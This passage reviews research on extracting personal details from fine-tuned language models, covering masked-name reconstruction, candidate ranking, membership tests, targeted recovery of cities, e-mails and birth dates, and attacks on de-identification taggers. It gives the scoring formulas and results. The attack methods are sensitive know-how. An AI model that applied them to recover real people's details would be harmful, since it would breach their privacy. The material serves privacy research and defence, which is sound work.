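The base model's loss, L_r, corrects for names that are likely under any model. An ordinary name has a low loss whether or not it was in the private text, so a low L alone is weak evidence that it was. If L is low and L_r is high, fine-tuning probably lowered the loss. The constant b controls the strength of this correction. At b = 0, the score depends only on the ratio of the two losses. As b grows, differences in L_r matter less, until the ranking is the same as for L alone.

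An example with three invented candidates and invented losses shows why a middle value can help:

| Candidate | L (fine-tuned) | L_r (base) | Score at b = 0 | Score at b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Marlow | 1.9 | 2.4 | −0.21 | −0.57 |
| Ottoline Pashcroft | 2.0 | 4.0 | −0.50 | **−0.67** |
| Zebulon Quarrick | 2.6 | 5.5 | **−0.53** | −0.65 |

Ranking by the fine-tuned model's loss alone would select Jane Marlow, an ordinary name that was already likely under the base model. Ranking by the pure ratio selects Zebulon Quarrick. His name fits the sentence worst of the three, but it was so improbable under the base model that a modest improvement gives it the best ratio. At b = 2, Pashcroft's score is 2.0 / (4.0 + 2) − 1 = −0.67, the lowest of the three.

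Meng and colleagues also prove that the constant never overturns a unanimous verdict. If candidate j beats candidate k on loss alone, then L_j < L_k. If it also beats k on the ratio, then L_j × L_r,k < L_k × L_r,j. Multiplying the first inequality by b and adding it to the second gives

L_j × (L_r,k + b) < L_k × (L_r,j + b)

which means that j has the lower score for every positive b.

The best value of b depends mostly on the model. It was 2.0 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 2.5 for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion and 1.0 for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5 Mini, accuracy kept rising with b, so the researchers dropped the base model. A real attacker can't check guesses against the private text, so would have to tune b elsewhere, for example on a public dataset.

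If the same masked entity occurs several times in a passage, R.R. cuts the passage at each occurrence, scores the pieces separately and adds up the scores. It also handles different entities one at a time, so ten candidates for each of four entities take 40 scores instead of the 10,000 needed to try every combination.

### How often R.R. succeeds

Meng and colleagues tested the attack on ECHR judgments, Enron e-mails and LLM-PC, a set of 1,500 synthetic texts from a privacy competition at the NeurIPS 2024 conference. They fine-tuned each model for three passes over the data. The table shows top-1 accuracy over all entity types for Llama 3.1 8B. "Direct request" means asking the model outright what belongs in the gap.

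| Method | ECHR | Enron | LLM-PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 6.1% | 2.6% | 10.3% |
| Continuation | 13.5% | 19.0% | 8.3% |
| Sampling and ranking, after Lukas and colleagues | 13.2% | 19.1% | 11.7% |
| R.R. | 25.7% | 33.3% | 28.9% |

R.R. was roughly twice as accurate as the best older method on ECHR and LLM-PC, and about 75% more accurate on Enron. It also came first on the three smaller models, where its accuracy ranged from 11.1% (Phi-3.5 Mini on ECHR) to 26.5% (Llama 3.2 3B on LLM-PC). The researchers suspect that direct requests do badly partly because safety training makes the models refuse.

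R.R.'s 25.7% on ECHR does not show an improvement over the 18.3% for GPT-2 Large. The R.R. figure covers all entity types, including places, which R.R. restores more easily than names. It also includes any entities that the base model could have guessed. Any guess that contains the true entity also counts as correct, such as "4 March 2019" for "2019".

Accuracy was generally higher on longer passages. For Llama 3.1 8B on ECHR, it rose from 23% on passages of 50 to 100 words to 35% on those of 150 to 200 words. On Enron, it was slightly higher at 100 to 150 words than at 150 to 200. Lukas and colleagues likewise found that very long contexts slightly lowered accuracy when the attacker chose from a list. They suggest that a model memorises less per token in a long record.

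### How much the context gives away

A model can guess some masked passages correctly without having memorised the private text. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, measured what a model can restore without fine-tuning on the documents. They used 127 ECHR judgments in which human annotators had marked what to mask. A Mistral model with 12 billion parameters restored 0.9% of the masked passages exactly and none of the direct identifiers, such as names. A much smaller model that they had trained to fill gaps in Wikipedia biographies did about as badly.

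The attack improved much more once the model could search other documents. With a collection of legal summaries, reports and related texts, both models restored about 11% of the masked entities exactly. When the collection also held the original judgments, the smaller model restored 66%, including 29% of direct identifiers. This suggests that the attacker mostly lacks the facts of the case, some of which a model fine-tuned on the originals can supply. Context alone is therefore unlikely to explain R.R.'s results on ECHR, although the two studies masked different entities and scored the guesses differently.

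The scoring method alone can greatly change the results. When Charpentier and Lison also gave credit for each token of a guess that occurs in the original, Mistral's score rose from 0.9% to 25% for the same guesses.

The text around a masked detail can also contain the detail itself, or most of it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that such cues explain most reported reconstructions of e-mail addresses and phone numbers. They tested multilingual models on passages in 32 languages from the models' original training text. For each passage, they measured the longest run of characters that the prompt shared with the masked detail, as a fraction of the detail's length.

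The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.1% of e-mail addresses. When it succeeded, the prompt already contained an unbroken stretch covering 90% of the address on average, compared with 50% when it failed. For phone numbers, the averages were 85% and 18%. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a fax number or an extension that differed by only a digit or two. When Luo and colleagues kept only passages with little such overlap, the success rate fell to almost zero.

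These models had not been fine-tuned on a small private dataset, where memorisation may well be stronger, and a name in a court judgment seldom has a near-copy beside it. The criticism applies most to studies that count every correct guess. The GPT-2 experiments excluded whatever the base model got right, which removes many of these cases because the base model has the same cues.

### Choosing from a list

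Candidate inference uses the same algorithm as the ranking attack of Lukas and colleagues, without the sampling step. The attacker fills the other masks, tries each candidate name and keeps the one that gives the lowest perplexity.

For GPT-2 Large on ECHR, this method picked the right name 70% of the time from 100 candidates and 51% of the time from 500. The figures were 51% and 34% on Enron, and 28% and 16% on the Yelp reviews. The researchers think the judgments and e-mails leak more because they repeat the same details in similarly built sentences, while reviews have less structure.

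The attack still succeeded about half the time on ECHR when the list was made five times longer, a drop of 19 percentage points. A staff directory or a clinic's patient list could easily be that long.

### Why finding the name is often harder than recognising it

The attacker chose the right name in 51% of cases when given a list of 500, but in only 18% when given 64 names sampled from the model, using the same ranking, model and dataset. Accuracy fell because the shorter list often lacks the right name. Lukas and colleagues report that when the right name is among the sampled candidates, the attack picks it about 70% of the time. At that rate, 18% accuracy would mean that sampling found the right name in only about a quarter of cases.

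A model can rank a name above other candidates even if it rarely generates that name. Suppose the model gives "Ottoline Pashcroft" a probability of 0.001 after "On 4 March 2019". The chance that at least one of 64 continuations has her name at that point is only about 6%, and the attacker would need almost 700 for an even chance. Once her name is on the candidate list, it only has to score higher than the other names, and the words about Tarnbeck Freight now raise its score.

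Methods that build an answer token by token can also discard the most likely answer before completing it. Furukawa and Oprea give the example of a date, where a model may at first assign a higher probability to "12/1" than to "12/3", even though the complete "12/31" is more likely than "12/11". A search that keeps only the most likely partial answers may drop "12/3" before adding the last digit. Names that start with an unusual syllable have the same problem.

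Nearly all of R.R.'s advantage over the older ranking attack must come from better candidates. The strongest evidence for this comes from changing one step of R.R. at a time. When R.R.'s candidates were ranked by the fine-tuned model's loss alone, Llama 3.1 8B reached 25.6% on ECHR, 33.0% on Enron and 28.6% on LLM-PC. The full formula adds less than half a percentage point to each.

Meng and colleagues also tracked what share of the true entities appeared among the candidates over 50 rounds of queries. Continuation stopped finding new ones after the first few rounds because it kept producing much the same answers. This would explain why ranking its candidates helped so little on the newer models. With R.R., the share was still rising after 50 rounds, so an attacker who ran more queries could expect to find more.

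The formula's small effect also means that an attacker without the exact base model is hardly worse off. Leaving that model out lowers R.R.'s score by at most 1.1 percentage points on any of the four models and three datasets. This largely resolves a disagreement over whether R.R. can assume that attackers have the base model. Meng and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because common licences for open models require developers to state which model they adapted, while Furukawa and Oprea call it unrealistic.

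How the attacker uses the base model matters more. Subtracting its loss (L − L_r) lowered accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B to 19.7%, 27.2% and 19.0%. Subtraction favours the candidate whose loss fell most between the base model and the fine-tuned model, even if that candidate still fits the sentence badly. In the worked example, it would pick Zebulon Quarrick by a wide margin.

Always choosing correctly between the plain loss and the ratio wouldn't have helped much either. On LLM-PC, both gave the right answer for 1,495 of the 5,907 entities, and exactly one did for another 326. An attacker who always knew which to use would have recovered 31% of them, compared with 28.9% for R.R.

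Recognition can still be the weaker step in other settings. Furukawa and Oprea tried to recover the city of a known person from a fine-tuned medical chatbot, using the training record with its personal details removed. The right city was among the first 50 guesses in 22.6% of attempts but among the first five in only 3.3%. The base model's rates were 8.0% and 0.9%, so some of the correct cities far down the list were there by luck. Their method ranks each city only by how well it follows the prompt, with no later text, like the mention of Tarnbeck Freight, to check it against.

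### Testing a single value

Satvaty and colleagues built the EL-MIA (entity-level membership inference attack) benchmark for the case where an attacker already has a particular name in mind. The attacker tests a value in a template, which is a training sentence with one value removed.

The benchmark uses an open collection of realistic texts with labelled personal details of 56 types, from names and phone numbers to currency codes. For each test, the researchers copy a training sentence and replace one value with a false one. In the running example, the copy would replace Pashcroft with Edmund Vask. The false values come from the training text in one version, from outside it in another, and equally from both in a third. Those from the training text are the hardest to reject because the model has learned them too, in different sentences.

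Their first method compares the value with a few plausible alternatives:

LLR(v | S) = log P(v | S) − log( (1/N) × Σ P(v′ᵢ | S) )

S is the masked sentence, and v′₁ to v′_N are other values of the same type and similar length (five in the experiments). If the model gives Pashcroft a probability of 0.0006 and the five alternatives 0.0002 on average, the score is log(0.0006/0.0002) = log 3, or about 1.1. This is candidate inference on a small scale, except that the attacker wants a yes-or-no answer and can't assume that any of the names is right. A variant scores the words after the value instead of the value itself.

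The researchers further trained five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, and reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a true value scores higher than a false one. Guessing would give 50%. After one pass over the data, four older membership tests scored between 50.8% and 54.1%. The variant that uses the words after the value performed best for every model size and benchmark version. Its highest result on the mixed version was 62.2%, with the 1-billion-parameter model.

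That is better than chance but not much use to an attacker. If the test is set to let through 5% of false values, it lets through only 11% of true ones. With equal numbers of true and false values, nearly a third of the values that pass would be false.

Whole records are much easier to test than single values. On the ECHR judgments, Lukas and colleagues told training sentences from other sentences with an AUC of 96%. Two unrelated sentences differ in many ways that the model may have memorised, while the two sentences in an EL-MIA test differ in a single value. The amount of training probably matters too, since the GPT-2 models were trained until they stopped improving on held-out text.

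In the EL-MIA experiments, too, every attack improved with more passes over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model was the most exposed during the first two passes. The larger models caught up sharply in the third, so a test after one pass can mislead about which model is safest. From the second pass on, the attack also worked better when more text came before the value.

The attack requires the exact wording of the training sentence, and Satvaty and colleagues have not tested paraphrases. The method in *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) works without a template or probabilities and reaches an AUC of up to 97% for people. However, it tests whether a model's original training text contained information about someone, not whether a name belongs in a particular sentence.

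## Recovering the details of a known person

An attacker may know whose details to look for but have no masked document to fill in. Suppose the law firm has fine-tuned a chatbot on conversations with its clients, and someone who knows Ottoline Pashcroft's name wants to find her e-mail address, city or birth date. Furukawa and Oprea call this targeted reconstruction.

### The right detail for the right person

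In untargeted extraction, any real detail from the private text counts as a success. An attacker targeting a known person needs a correct pair [x, y], where x identifies the person and y is the detail. Suppose the training text gives Pashcroft's birth date as 3 May 1981 and Edmund Vask's as 12 December 1975. If the model answers a prompt about Pashcroft with 12 December 1975, it has leaked a real birth date, but the attacker has the wrong date for her.

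A correct match between a name and an e-mail address doesn't prove memorisation either, because many addresses can be guessed from their owners' names. Luo and colleagues tested this with multilingual models and people from the models' original training text. Given a name, their largest model produced the right address in only 172 cases, or 0.06% of prompts. Of these addresses, 143 were Gmail accounts, and on average the name supplied 95% of the part before the @ sign. When given the text that had preceded the addresses in training, the model produced only three of the 172. The models could even produce addresses from text outside their training data when the prompt gave strong enough clues.

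The low success rate may not apply to models fine-tuned on private text. But anyone who reports recovered e-mail addresses has to show that the model did more than guess them from the names. A city or birth date is much harder to guess from a name, though a common city will sometimes be right by luck.

### Invented patients and clients

Furukawa and Oprea took real medical and legal questions from Reddit, together with their answers, and used each exchange as the opening of a conversation. A language model then wrote further turns in which the user needs help that involves personal details, such as finding a nearby clinic, e-mailing a doctor or drafting a court filing.

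The details belong to invented people. The researchers matched each question to a person whose age, sex, habits and medical history fitted it, so that a smoker's question, for example, would not go to a non-smoker. On average, each person appears in 2.7 medical conversations or 2.5 legal ones. To make e-mail addresses harder to guess, the researchers usually added digits and letters to the person's name.

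They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and attacked it after five passes over the data. The attacker can see next-token probabilities but has neither the model's weights nor the base model.

The attacker always knows the target's name, and at the lowest level of knowledge that is all. Other attackers also have one of the following:

- background such as age, sex, race or profession
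- fewer than ten keywords about the person's symptoms or legal dispute
- a summary of the problem in at most two sentences
- the assistant's original reply up to the missing detail, with other personal details removed

Another attacker knows nothing else about the target but knows what the training conversations look like. This attacker imitates one of those conversations, using a generic problem such as a headache or a wage dispute.

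### How COVA finds and ranks answers

Furukawa and Oprea designed their method, COVA (coverage-aware decoding), to avoid losing correct answers that start with an unlikely token. It keeps more unfinished answers alive than the usual search methods do:

1. COVA extends every unfinished answer with several likely tokens. It draws up two shortlists, one with a fixed number of tokens and one that covers a fixed share of the probability (95% for cities and e-mail addresses, 99% for dates), and uses the shorter.
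2. It discards answers that break the expected format and moves complete ones to a separate list.
3. When 500 or more unfinished answers have accumulated, it keeps the best 300. Beam search, a standard alternative, cuts back to a fixed number after every token.
4. It stops when no unfinished answer is more probable than the worst complete answer on the list. Adding tokens can only make an answer less probable, so none of the unfinished ones could still overtake.

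COVA then discounts answers that would be probable for anyone. It compares two prompts to the same fine-tuned model. One contains what the attacker knows about the target, and the other asks for the same type of detail without mentioning a person:

score(C) = log P(C | target) − log P(C | anyone)

With invented probabilities for Pashcroft's city, the calculation looks like this:

| City | Probability for Pashcroft | Probability for anyone | Score |
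|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.020 | 0.025 | −0.22 |
| Leeds | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.18 |
| Harrowmere | 0.004 | 0.0002 | **3.00** |

London is the most probable answer, although Pashcroft's name makes it slightly less likely. Harrowmere is one-fifth as probable as London, but Pashcroft's name makes it twenty times more likely than it would be for anyone else, so it ranks first.

Subtraction can also give very improbable answers high scores. If the model gave a tiny place called Quarrick Sands a probability of 0.00003 for Pashcroft and 0.000001 for anyone, its score would be 3.40, higher than Harrowmere's. A similar subtraction lowered the accuracy of R.R. on masked documents. COVA reduces this problem by rescoring only the ten most probable cities or the twenty most probable dates, which would normally exclude Quarrick Sands.

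As a result, the discount can change which answers are in the first five but not which are in the first 25 or 50, so any advantage COVA has over older methods at 50 guesses must come from its wider search. Furukawa and Oprea don't apply the discount to e-mail addresses, because an address depends so much on the name that a prompt without the name gives no useful comparison.

The wider search helped most with cities. When the attacker knew only the name, COVA had the right city among its first 50 guesses in 15.7% of attempts on the medical data and 36.0% on the legal data, compared with 8.6% and 15.9% for the best older method. For e-mail addresses in the medical data, COVA reached 15.9% and beam search 10.1%. When the attacker had the masked medical record and only five guesses, though, beam search found slightly more e-mail addresses than COVA (7.9% against 7.3%).

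Showing the model eight public examples of names with their details, a technique from earlier work, did not reliably help. On the medical data, it cut COVA's success rate from 15.7% to 5.0% for cities and from 15.9% to 8.0% for e-mail addresses. On the legal data, it raised the success rate for cities from 36.0% to 41.9%.

### Success at each level of knowledge

The table shows how often the right answer was among the first 50 guesses on the medical data. Furukawa and Oprea first average the results for each person, then across people, so that someone with many conversations doesn't count more than others.

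| What the attacker knows besides the name | City, base model | City, fine-tuned | E-mail, fine-tuned | Birth date, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.1% | 15.7% | 15.9% | 0.2% |
| Background | 12.4% | 20.9% | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Keywords | 12.2% | 19.8% | 21.0% | 0.4% |
| Summary | 12.1% | 20.0% | 20.7% | 0.4% |
| Format of the conversations | 7.6% | 22.3% | 21.1% | 0.2% |
| Masked record | 8.0% | 22.6% | 20.8% | 2.6% |

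With five guesses rather than 50, the attacker found the city in 2.3% to 3.3% of cases, the e-mail address in 4.6% to 7.4% and the birth date in at most 0.3%. Given only the name and 50 guesses, the base model produced the right e-mail address 7.9% of the time, half the fine-tuned model's rate.

Information besides the name helped attackers recover e-mail addresses, but the kind of information made little difference. For cities, an attacker who imitated the format of the conversations gained about as much from fine-tuning (14.7 percentage points) as one who had the masked record (14.6). Keeping records secret may therefore protect an organisation less than it expects if its replies have a recognisable style.

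Part of these gains may have another explanation. Fine-tuning also teaches the model which cities are common in the dataset and what its e-mail addresses usually look like. Fifty guesses based on that knowledge would beat the base model even if the model had never linked Pashcroft to Harrowmere. Subtracting the base model's score doesn't remove this effect, but testing the attack on invented people left out of fine-tuning would.

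For cities, the results within five guesses are better evidence of a link to the person, because the discount can affect them. Fine-tuning added only 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points.

The legal results show how much recovery depends on the dataset. With a name alone, the attacker found the city within 50 guesses in 36.0% of cases, but the base model already reached 30.4% because the legal clients live in a smaller range of cities. For e-mail addresses, the success rate was 13.6% with the masked record and 14.9% with the name alone, counting each person equally. Counting each attempt equally instead raises the masked-record rate to 20.1%, so the order of the levels can depend on the averaging method.

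Birth dates were much harder to recover. Background information raised the success rate on the medical data from 0.2% to 1.5%, probably because it can include the person's age. But an attacker who knows the age could do better without the model, since fifty random dates from the right twelve months would include the birth date about 14% of the time.

Furukawa and Oprea also looked for the link between repetition and leakage that Lukas and colleagues had found for names, but saw no consistent pattern. No detail in Furukawa and Oprea's data occurs more than about ten times, while earlier studies included details that occurred up to 100 times. The earlier studies also counted a detail as leaked even if the model did not connect it to the right person.

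### Model size and family

Larger models learned more of the links. Furukawa and Oprea compared three sizes of Qwen2.5, using an attacker who had a summary of the target's symptoms. Within five guesses, fine-tuning changed the success rate for e-mail addresses by −0.6 percentage points in the model with 3 billion parameters, +4.8 in the one with 7 billion and +13.8 in the one with 14 billion. Birth dates remained difficult to recover, and fine-tuning raised the largest model's success rate by 1.5 points within 50 guesses.

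Models of similar size can also differ. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 leaked more birth dates and fewer cities than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and about as many e-mail addresses. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model leaked little more after fine-tuning than before.

The attack also works on a commercial model that an attacker can reach only through its provider. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the medical conversations. Google's interface shows only the 20 most likely next tokens and cannot score an answer the attacker supplies, so they had to search among those tokens and skip the discount. Given only the person's name and 50 guesses, the attack recovered cities 2.9% of the time before fine-tuning and 8.1% after, and e-mail addresses 5.5% of the time before and 13.2% after.

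### Details that appear only in the input

In Furukawa and Oprea's data, the personal details appear in the assistant's replies, so the model learns to write them. Many organisations train models for tasks that never require this. For example, a hospital might want a model that reads a patient's record and returns only a diagnosis code, where the patient's name is in the input but never in the answer.

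Such a name can still affect the model. If the training loss covers the whole text, the model is trained to predict the name like any other word. If the loss covers only the answer, the name influences training indirectly, because the model computes the answer from text that includes the name.

In all four setups tested in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, malicious training records made the model reproduce the meaning of more of the users' questions, even when the training loss covered only the responses.

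An early sign that classifiers can leak their inputs came from GPT-3. Sun, Zemour and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train the model to sort Enron e-mails into seven folders (*Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?*). The training answers contained only folder names. The researchers got the model to write free text 1,800 times and removed the details that GPT-3 had also produced before fine-tuning. They were left with 256 real details from the e-mails, 4.1% of those in the data, including names of people and organisations.

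Precision was only 2.5%, so about 39 of every 40 candidates were wrong. Some of the matching numbers and sums of money may also be coincidences. OpenAI did not disclose how its service trained the models, so the training loss may have included the e-mails themselves.

Sun and colleagues also trained GPT-3 to write an e-mail from its subject line, so the details were part of the answer the model learned to produce. With about 150 e-mails in the training data, the model reproduced 28% of their details when given the original subject lines and 26% when given new ones. An ordinary user of such a tool could therefore see other people's details without attempting an attack. The two experiments don't show how much more a model leaks when the details are in the answer, because the second used far fewer e-mails and did not exclude details the base model already produced.

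### The Munich hospital experiments

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* studies input-only details more systematically. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich fine-tuned models on three datasets:

- about 27,600 synthetic financial documents in seven languages, which the model sorts into 52 classes
- 2,553 German pathology reports on bone and soft-tissue tumours, from which the model extracts five fields
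- 26,306 German discharge summaries, from which the model writes a follow-up plan

Since the real follow-up plans sometimes contain personal details, the researchers masked those before training.

One way to test for memorisation is to give the model the 50 tokens that came before a name in the training text and check whether the name appears in the next 25 tokens it generates. A stronger version of the attack also supplies the name's first letter. A looser count accepts any name from the dataset, even one from another document, so it measures whether the model produces real names without testing whether it connects them to the right record.

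The table shows results for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, with the number of different names in brackets.

| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Financial documents, right name | 3,402 (1,758) | 3,601 (1,720) |
| Discharge summaries, right name | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Discharge summaries, right name, first letter given | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Discharge summaries, any name | 1,940 (719) | 1,604 (1,334) |
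| Discharge summaries, any name, first letter given | 9,638 (3,974) | 11,754 (4,453) |

Most of the leakage was already there before fine-tuning. On the financial documents, the share of names the attack recovered rose only from 10.0% to 11.3%, and the number of different names fell slightly. The jump from 25 to 91 on the discharge summaries comes from a single training run. Over five runs, the average was 46, with 14 different names, about as many as the base model produced. Fine-tuning mainly made the model repeat the same few correct names.

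The looser count gives more support for memorisation. The fine-tuned model produced nearly twice as many different names from the discharge summaries as the base model, although the five runs ranged from 343 to 2,014 names. It also gave the true names clearly higher probabilities. These results suggest that the model learned names from the hospital's files, but are much weaker evidence that it learned which name belongs to which record.

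The paper's figures for the pathology reports conflict. One count of names from anywhere in the dataset rises from 6 to 11 after fine-tuning, while another falls from 196 to 81.

Changing the wording of the request greatly raised the looser count, to 17,725 different names for the fine-tuned model. The researchers conclude that their basic attack underestimates memorisation, but the base model produced 17,282 names with the same request, so nearly all of the increase is baseline leakage.

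The paper doesn't state whether the loss covered the inputs. If the loss did cover them, the model was directly learning to predict the names, and a developer who computes the loss only on the answers might see less leakage.

### What affected leakage in Munich

The frequency of a name in the discharge summaries explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the attack produced it (R² = 0.237). Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold. They suspect that the surrounding text and the usefulness of a name for the task matter more than repetition.

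The attack succeeded much more often with 50-token prompts than with 25-token ones, but longer prompts usually made little further difference. Language had a moderate effect in the financial documents, where the share of names recovered was three to four percentage points higher in English and Spanish than in German, Italian or Swedish. Those documents are synthetic, so the difference may not carry over to real ones.

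Larger models produced more correct names before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number. On the discharge summaries, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters produced the right name 13 times before fine-tuning and 8 times afterwards. For Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, the count fell from 51 to 40. In Furukawa and Oprea's results, by contrast, the largest model gained most. One possible reason is that their models had to write the details. Another is that Furukawa and Oprea updated all of each model's weights, while the Munich researchers trained only a small set of added ones.

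The effect of the task is hard to separate from that of the data. Earlier research on fine-tuning found more memorisation in tasks that require long answers than in classification. In Munich the classifier leaked the most names, but it was also the only model trained on synthetic documents, and the base model could already produce many of the names in them. On the pathology reports, a model that had to answer in a fixed format leaked about as much as models without that restriction.

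### Copying a detail instead of storing it

A detail that the model can read in its input may leave little trace even if the answer repeats it. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, tested this at OpenAI with invented four-digit codes. The model always had to write the code in its answer, and the loss covered only the answer. In some training records the input showed the code, and in others the researchers had blacked it out. Afterwards they hid the code from the input and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by probability. They report the result as exposure:

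exposure = log₂ 10,000 − log₂ r

where r is the rank of the true code. A code in first place scores 13.3. One in the middle of the ranking, where a code that the model had not memorised would typically be, scores 1.

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model, GPT-OSS-20B, to classify bank customers' questions. When the training input showed the code, median exposure was still below 1.2 after the model had seen each code 64 times, but when the code was hidden from the input, the median reached the maximum after 16 times. Training does little to make a model store a code that it can copy from the input, and when the researchers put a different code in the input, the model trained on visible codes copied the new one every time.

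Schwarzschild and colleagues also show that counting repetitions can mislead, because a code's exposure also depends on when it appears in training and what other codes are in the data. In a smaller model that rewrote e-mails, codes that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.3 if all eight came early in training and 6.8 if they came late. In the bank task, when the learning rate fell during training, codes that came early had higher exposure than those that came late. The exposure of codes that appeared four times rose from 3.4 to the maximum when the training data also contained more frequent codes. These effects may help explain why repetition predicted so little in Munich and in the medical and legal conversations.

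The experiments are relevant to Furukawa and Oprea's success rates, although they do not cover details that appear only in inputs. In Furukawa and Oprea's sample conversation, a user asks for an e-mail to a doctor that gives her birth date and e-mail address. The assistant fills in both, although neither appears earlier in the conversation. Because the model cannot copy these details, training pushes it to store them. A chatbot that always receives such details in its input would probably leak fewer of them.

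## Inferring names from a de-identification model

A de-identification model finds names and other identifiers in a text so that software can remove them. It is a kind of entity tagger, and like the Munich classifier, it processes names without having to generate any. But its developers can't train it on masked text. They need documents in which the names are present and labelled, which for a hospital means patient records in their original form.

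Organisations also have good reasons to share such a model. *Privacy Risks in Text Masking Models for Anonymization* (Reimer, 2025), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, describes one that the Swedish courts administration is developing to mask court records before releasing them to the public. The model could save an estimated 400 million kronor a year. Other public bodies could use it too, but anyone who received it would have a model trained on the unmasked records.

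### Traces of training text in a tagger

Early evidence that taggers memorise came from spaCy, an open-source language toolkit. In *Unintended Memorization and Timing Attacks in Named Entity Recognition Models* (2022), Ali, Nguyen and colleagues trained spaCy's tagger to recognise secrets, using a single sentence that contained a password. They then put 2,000 candidate passwords into the same sentence and compared the tagger's confidence that each was a secret. The real password ranked first after fewer than ten passes over the sentence. Passwords, card numbers, phone numbers and IP addresses also reached the top when the sentence was a small part of about 2,500 documents, though this took more training.

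Ali and colleagues also trained the tagger on the 2014 i2b2 clinical notes. They tested whether an attacker who knows a labelled detail and the sentence around it could use the tagger's confidence to tell whether the detail came from the training notes. The AUC was between 70% and 80% for locations and 60% for ID numbers. The researchers suspect that locations leak more because they are ordinary words whose meaning the model already represents, but leave the question open. Since the attacker already knows the location, this result doesn't show that a masked location is easier to recover.

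Their second attack used only the time spaCy took to respond. spaCy keeps a table of words that includes those from its training text, and a word missing from the table takes a measurably different time to process. The attack identified training words with an AUC of 99%. Only taggers that keep such a table have this weakness.

### From hidden states to a name

Sutton and colleagues tried to recover names that the attacker doesn't already have, whereas the attacks on spaCy require a candidate to test. They attacked AnonCAT, a de-identification model based on RoBERTa, which is a fill-in model similar to BERT. The version they used was fine-tuned on 560 documents from University College London Hospitals, in which annotators had marked ten kinds of identifier.

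AnonCAT normally gives each token a label, such as "name" or "not an identifier". It first computes a hidden state for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. Hidden states contain much more information than labels, so they might retain traces of the training text that the labels don't show.

Suppose that an attacker has a clinic letter with the patient's name removed: "I reviewed █████, who has had episodes of breathlessness since March." The attack works as follows:

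1. The attacker collects other clinical notes in which the patients' names are known, and removes the names.
2. AnonCAT processes these notes, and the attacker records the hidden states. AnonCAT itself stays frozen, meaning that none of its parameters change, so it can't learn the names at this stage.
3. The attacker trains a second model to write the missing name from the hidden states. This attack model is a next-word model that starts with random parameters, and its training loss covers only the name.
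4. AnonCAT processes the clinic letter, and the attack model uses the resulting hidden states to write a name, such as "Ottoline Pashcroft".

In symbols, the guess is

x̂ = φ(h(x))

where x is the text without the name, h(x) its hidden states in AnonCAT and φ the attack model.

To vary the guesses, Sutton and colleagues sample each token from the 50 likeliest, with probabilities

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / t)

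where zᵢ is the attack model's raw score for token i and t is called the temperature. At t = 1, a token whose score is 3 points above another's is about 20 times as likely. At t = 3, it is only 2.7 times as likely. The temperature starts at 3 and falls to 1 by the tenth token, so the guesses differ mostly in how they begin.

### How many names the attack found

Sutton and colleagues used 771 files from the i2b2 notes, 616 to train the attack model and 155 to test it. The test files contained 236 masked patient names. Where a note used a short form such as "Ms Pashcroft", the attack still had to produce the full name. A guess counted as correct if it contained the whole name, so "Ottoline Pashcroft Pashcroft" would pass. This leniency was useful because the attack model often repeated itself instead of stopping.

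About 2% of first guesses were correct, or about five of 236 names. A count this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.7% to 5%, and the uncertainty is larger if some of the names belong to the same patient. Allowing up to ten guesses raised the success rate to at most about 8%.

The researchers also measured partial matches by aligning each guess with the real name as closely as possible and calculating the share of the name's tokens that the guess got wrong. The average stayed between roughly 0.8 and 0.9, so most guesses weren't close to the right name either.

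In the query-only version, the attacker can send text to AnonCAT but sees only the labels it returns. Sutton and colleagues therefore trained a copy of AnonCAT on the labels it gave to notes from two older clinical challenges, then attacked the copy's hidden states. With five guesses per name, full access did slightly better than query-only access on exact names and better by a wider margin on partial matches.

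### Whether the names came from the hospital's records

Sutton and colleagues conclude that their attack generates names used in training AnonCAT. The experiment doesn't support this, because the names they tested come from US notes and AnonCAT was fine-tuned on documents from a London hospital. Stubbs and Uzuner, who made the US collection, had also replaced the patients' real names with invented ones. The London documents could have made some names more likely in general, but they could not have taught AnonCAT which invented name belongs to which US patient.

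The correct guesses could instead have come from the notes used to train the attack model. Sutton and colleagues split the data by file to keep the test answers out of training, but the collection covers only 296 patients, so the 771 files average at least 2.6 per patient. If a patient has three files and one is in the test set, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of the others is in the training set. The attack model could have learned from one note that a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses is called Ottoline Pashcroft, then repeated the name for another of her notes. This assumes her substitute name is the same in all her files.

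Running the same attack on RoBERTa without the hospital's training could have tested this, but the paper reports no such control. Sutton and colleagues argue that the raw success rate is a fair measure of leakage because random guessing would succeed about 0% of the time. But the attack model's guesses aren't random, because it was trained on more than 1,000 examples from the same collection as the test names, and clues such as "Mr" can remain in the masked text.

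The copy in the query-only attack comes closest to a control. It was trained only on other notes labelled by AnonCAT, not on the hospital's documents, yet its hidden states were nearly as useful for recovering exact names. This suggests that the hospital's text contributed little to the 2%. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the notes used to train the copy may resemble the test notes more than the London documents do.

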